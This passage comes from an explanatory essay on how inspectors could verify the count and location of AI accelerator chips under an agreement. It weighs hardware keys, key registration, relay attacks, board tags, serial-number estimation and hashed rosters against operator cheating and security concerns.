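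Caliptra is an open design for a block of circuits that manufacturers can build into a processor or accelerator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022. An accelerator that contained it would have its own key, but the design's existence does not show which accelerators use it. Nellis and Cherney's report on Maia 300 doesn't mention Caliptra.

The clearest public evidence that an in-house accelerator has its own identity concerns Google's TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026. According to AMD, which makes the system's main processors, the system verifies each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. This check is meant to keep customers' data secret, but it implies that each TPU can prove its identity to the server next to it. An inspector would need that proof in a form she could check herself. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD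 Epyc, not its own Axion chips* noted that important security details remain unpublished and that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching TPUs to its protected virtual machines.

| Identifier | Copying | Spoofing | Moving | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset label | Easy | Easy | Easy | The operator |
| Serial number read by software | Easy for whoever writes the software | Easy | Stays with the chip unless the software changes it | The operator |
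| Key in the server (Titan, Nitro) | Hard | Possible with a relay | Does not follow the accelerator | The operator |
| Key in the accelerator (TPU 8tx, or any chip with Caliptra) | Hard | Possible with a relay | Follows the accelerator | The operator, unless inspectors register the keys |

The relay is a serious problem here because a missing accelerator can still sign the inspector's challenge. Suppose the company puts a dummy in a rack at site B and keeps the real accelerator, with its key intact, in the secret building. When the inspector sends the dummy a challenge, it can pass the challenge over the network to the real accelerator and return a genuine signature. She can prevent this by disconnecting the rack from outside networks before she tests it, or by timing the reply, as in the checks on exported chips.

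### Who holds the keys

An attestation from an Nvidia GPU shows an inspector that Nvidia, a company she isn't inspecting, recognizes the chip. If she is inspecting Google and Google certifies the TPU's key, the attestation shows only that Google recognizes its own chip. Google could certify 1,000 extra chips, or give a key to a device that only imitates a TPU. The chip's security protects the key from outsiders, but not from the chip's designer.

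She could solve most of this by registering the keys before the company receives the chips:

1. Each chip generates its own secret key in the factory, along with a matching *public key*, a number that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. Inspectors at the packager or the assembler record the public key.
3. At a data center, the inspector sends a challenge and checks the signature against her own register, without using the company's certificates.

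The company can no longer add chips to the register unnoticed. But it might have designed a hidden way to read the secret key out of the chip, which would let it make copies. Inspectors could have a laboratory examine a few randomly chosen chips. Fetter and Garwin proposed a similar check on soldiers' identity cards, to make sure nobody was copying or misusing them. An open design such as Caliptra makes the laboratory's work easier, because it knows what the circuits should look like.

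Chips that left the factory before registration began are harder to identify. Inspectors can record their public keys at the first count, but they have to trust that each key exists in only one chip. Chips without a key, which may include many of the older chips, could get a physical tag. Fetter and Garwin suggested attaching a tag with ordinary glue and recording an ultrasound image of the joint, because nobody could remove the tag and then recreate the same joint. That might be practical for a few thousand accelerators, but probably not for millions.

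### Chip, board or rack

A site with 100,000 Maia 300 chips would have about 1,042 racks and, if each board held four chips, 25,000 boards. An inspector would like to tag the racks, because there are far fewer racks than boards or chips.

Fetter and Garwin's rule for tanks was to tag the part that makes up much of the tank's value and is hard to remove or hide. A rack doesn't meet that standard, because technicians open it all the time. The company could spread its 1,000 borrowed accelerators over 250 racks, one board in each, and every rack would still have its genuine tag. Fetter and Garwin faced the same problem with mobile missiles, which are hard to tag directly because of their aerodynamics. They proposed tagging and sealing the canister and letting crews remove the missile only at monitored repair depots. A data center with about 22 hardware failures a day couldn't repair its racks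 under such a rule.

A tag on the board is much better. Moving a chip to another board takes a specialized workshop and may ruin the chip, so the company could not easily move 1,000 chips between two inspections. The borrowed accelerators would arrive as 250 boards among 25,000, which is again 1 percent, so reading 300 boards gives the same 95 percent chance.

The chip is still the better unit for the register. It does the computing that an agreement would limit, and it is the only place for a key that nobody can detach. Repair companies may also replace one chip on a board and return the board with the same label. A sensible arrangement would be to register chips, print their numbers on the boards where people can find them, and track shipments by rack, because the seller, the carrier and the buyer can match sealed units.

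The register also has to define what counts as one chip. Maia 300 joins several smaller pieces of silicon in one package, and Google's TPU 8i Max is a dual-chip system. If one company counts packages and another counts the pieces inside, their totals will not be comparable. System names are also unreliable, because the TPU 8tx uses the same accelerator silicon as the TPU 8t but pairs it with a different main processor. The simplest rule is one entry for each finished package that also records its computing power.

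### What operators are likely to object to

Operators will probably object first that identifiers reveal their capacity, and plain serial numbers can reveal a surprising amount. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If numbers run in sequence from 1 and an inspector reads k of them at random, the highest being m, a good estimate of the total is

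m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

If she reads 300 numbers and the highest is 1,395,000, the estimate is about 1,400,000, with a typical error of about 5,000. The real estimate would be rougher, because one site doesn't receive a random mix of all the chips, but analysts outside Amazon had been wrong about Trainium2 by more than a million chips. The objection is therefore sound for sequential numbers. A simple remedy is to use public keys, which look random, so a sample of them can't be used to estimate how many others exist.

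Operators will also worry about security, because a list of which accelerators are where would help a spy or a saboteur. At a site that serves a single AI developer, the list would also reveal how much computing power that developer has. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness needed to show compliance is believed to make a state less secure. They regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

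The confidential roster that Fetter and Garwin proposed for tanks can reduce this problem. The inspectors would hold only a hashed entry for each accelerator and its site. An accelerator borrowed from site A would fail the check at site B, because its entry is for site A. The inspector would learn whether the accelerators in front of her match entries for that site, but nothing about the rest of site A's stock.

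The company could still cheat by listing 1,000 accelerators twice, once at each site. The list would then have 201,000 entries for the two sites instead of 200,000, but the inspector would notice only if she knew how many accelerators should exist. A treaty cap would have provided that number for tanks, but for accelerators it would have to come from the factories. If the company added blank entries to hide its total, it could hide the 1,000 duplicates among them too. A hashed list can therefore hide how a company distributes its accelerators among its sites, but inspectors still need to know the total unless the company lets a neutral party check the full list for duplicates.

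Hyperscalers may be more willing to disclose how many chips they make than where their sites are. Amazon has already disclosed Trainium volumes, and Microsoft itself announced its plan for a million Maia chips.
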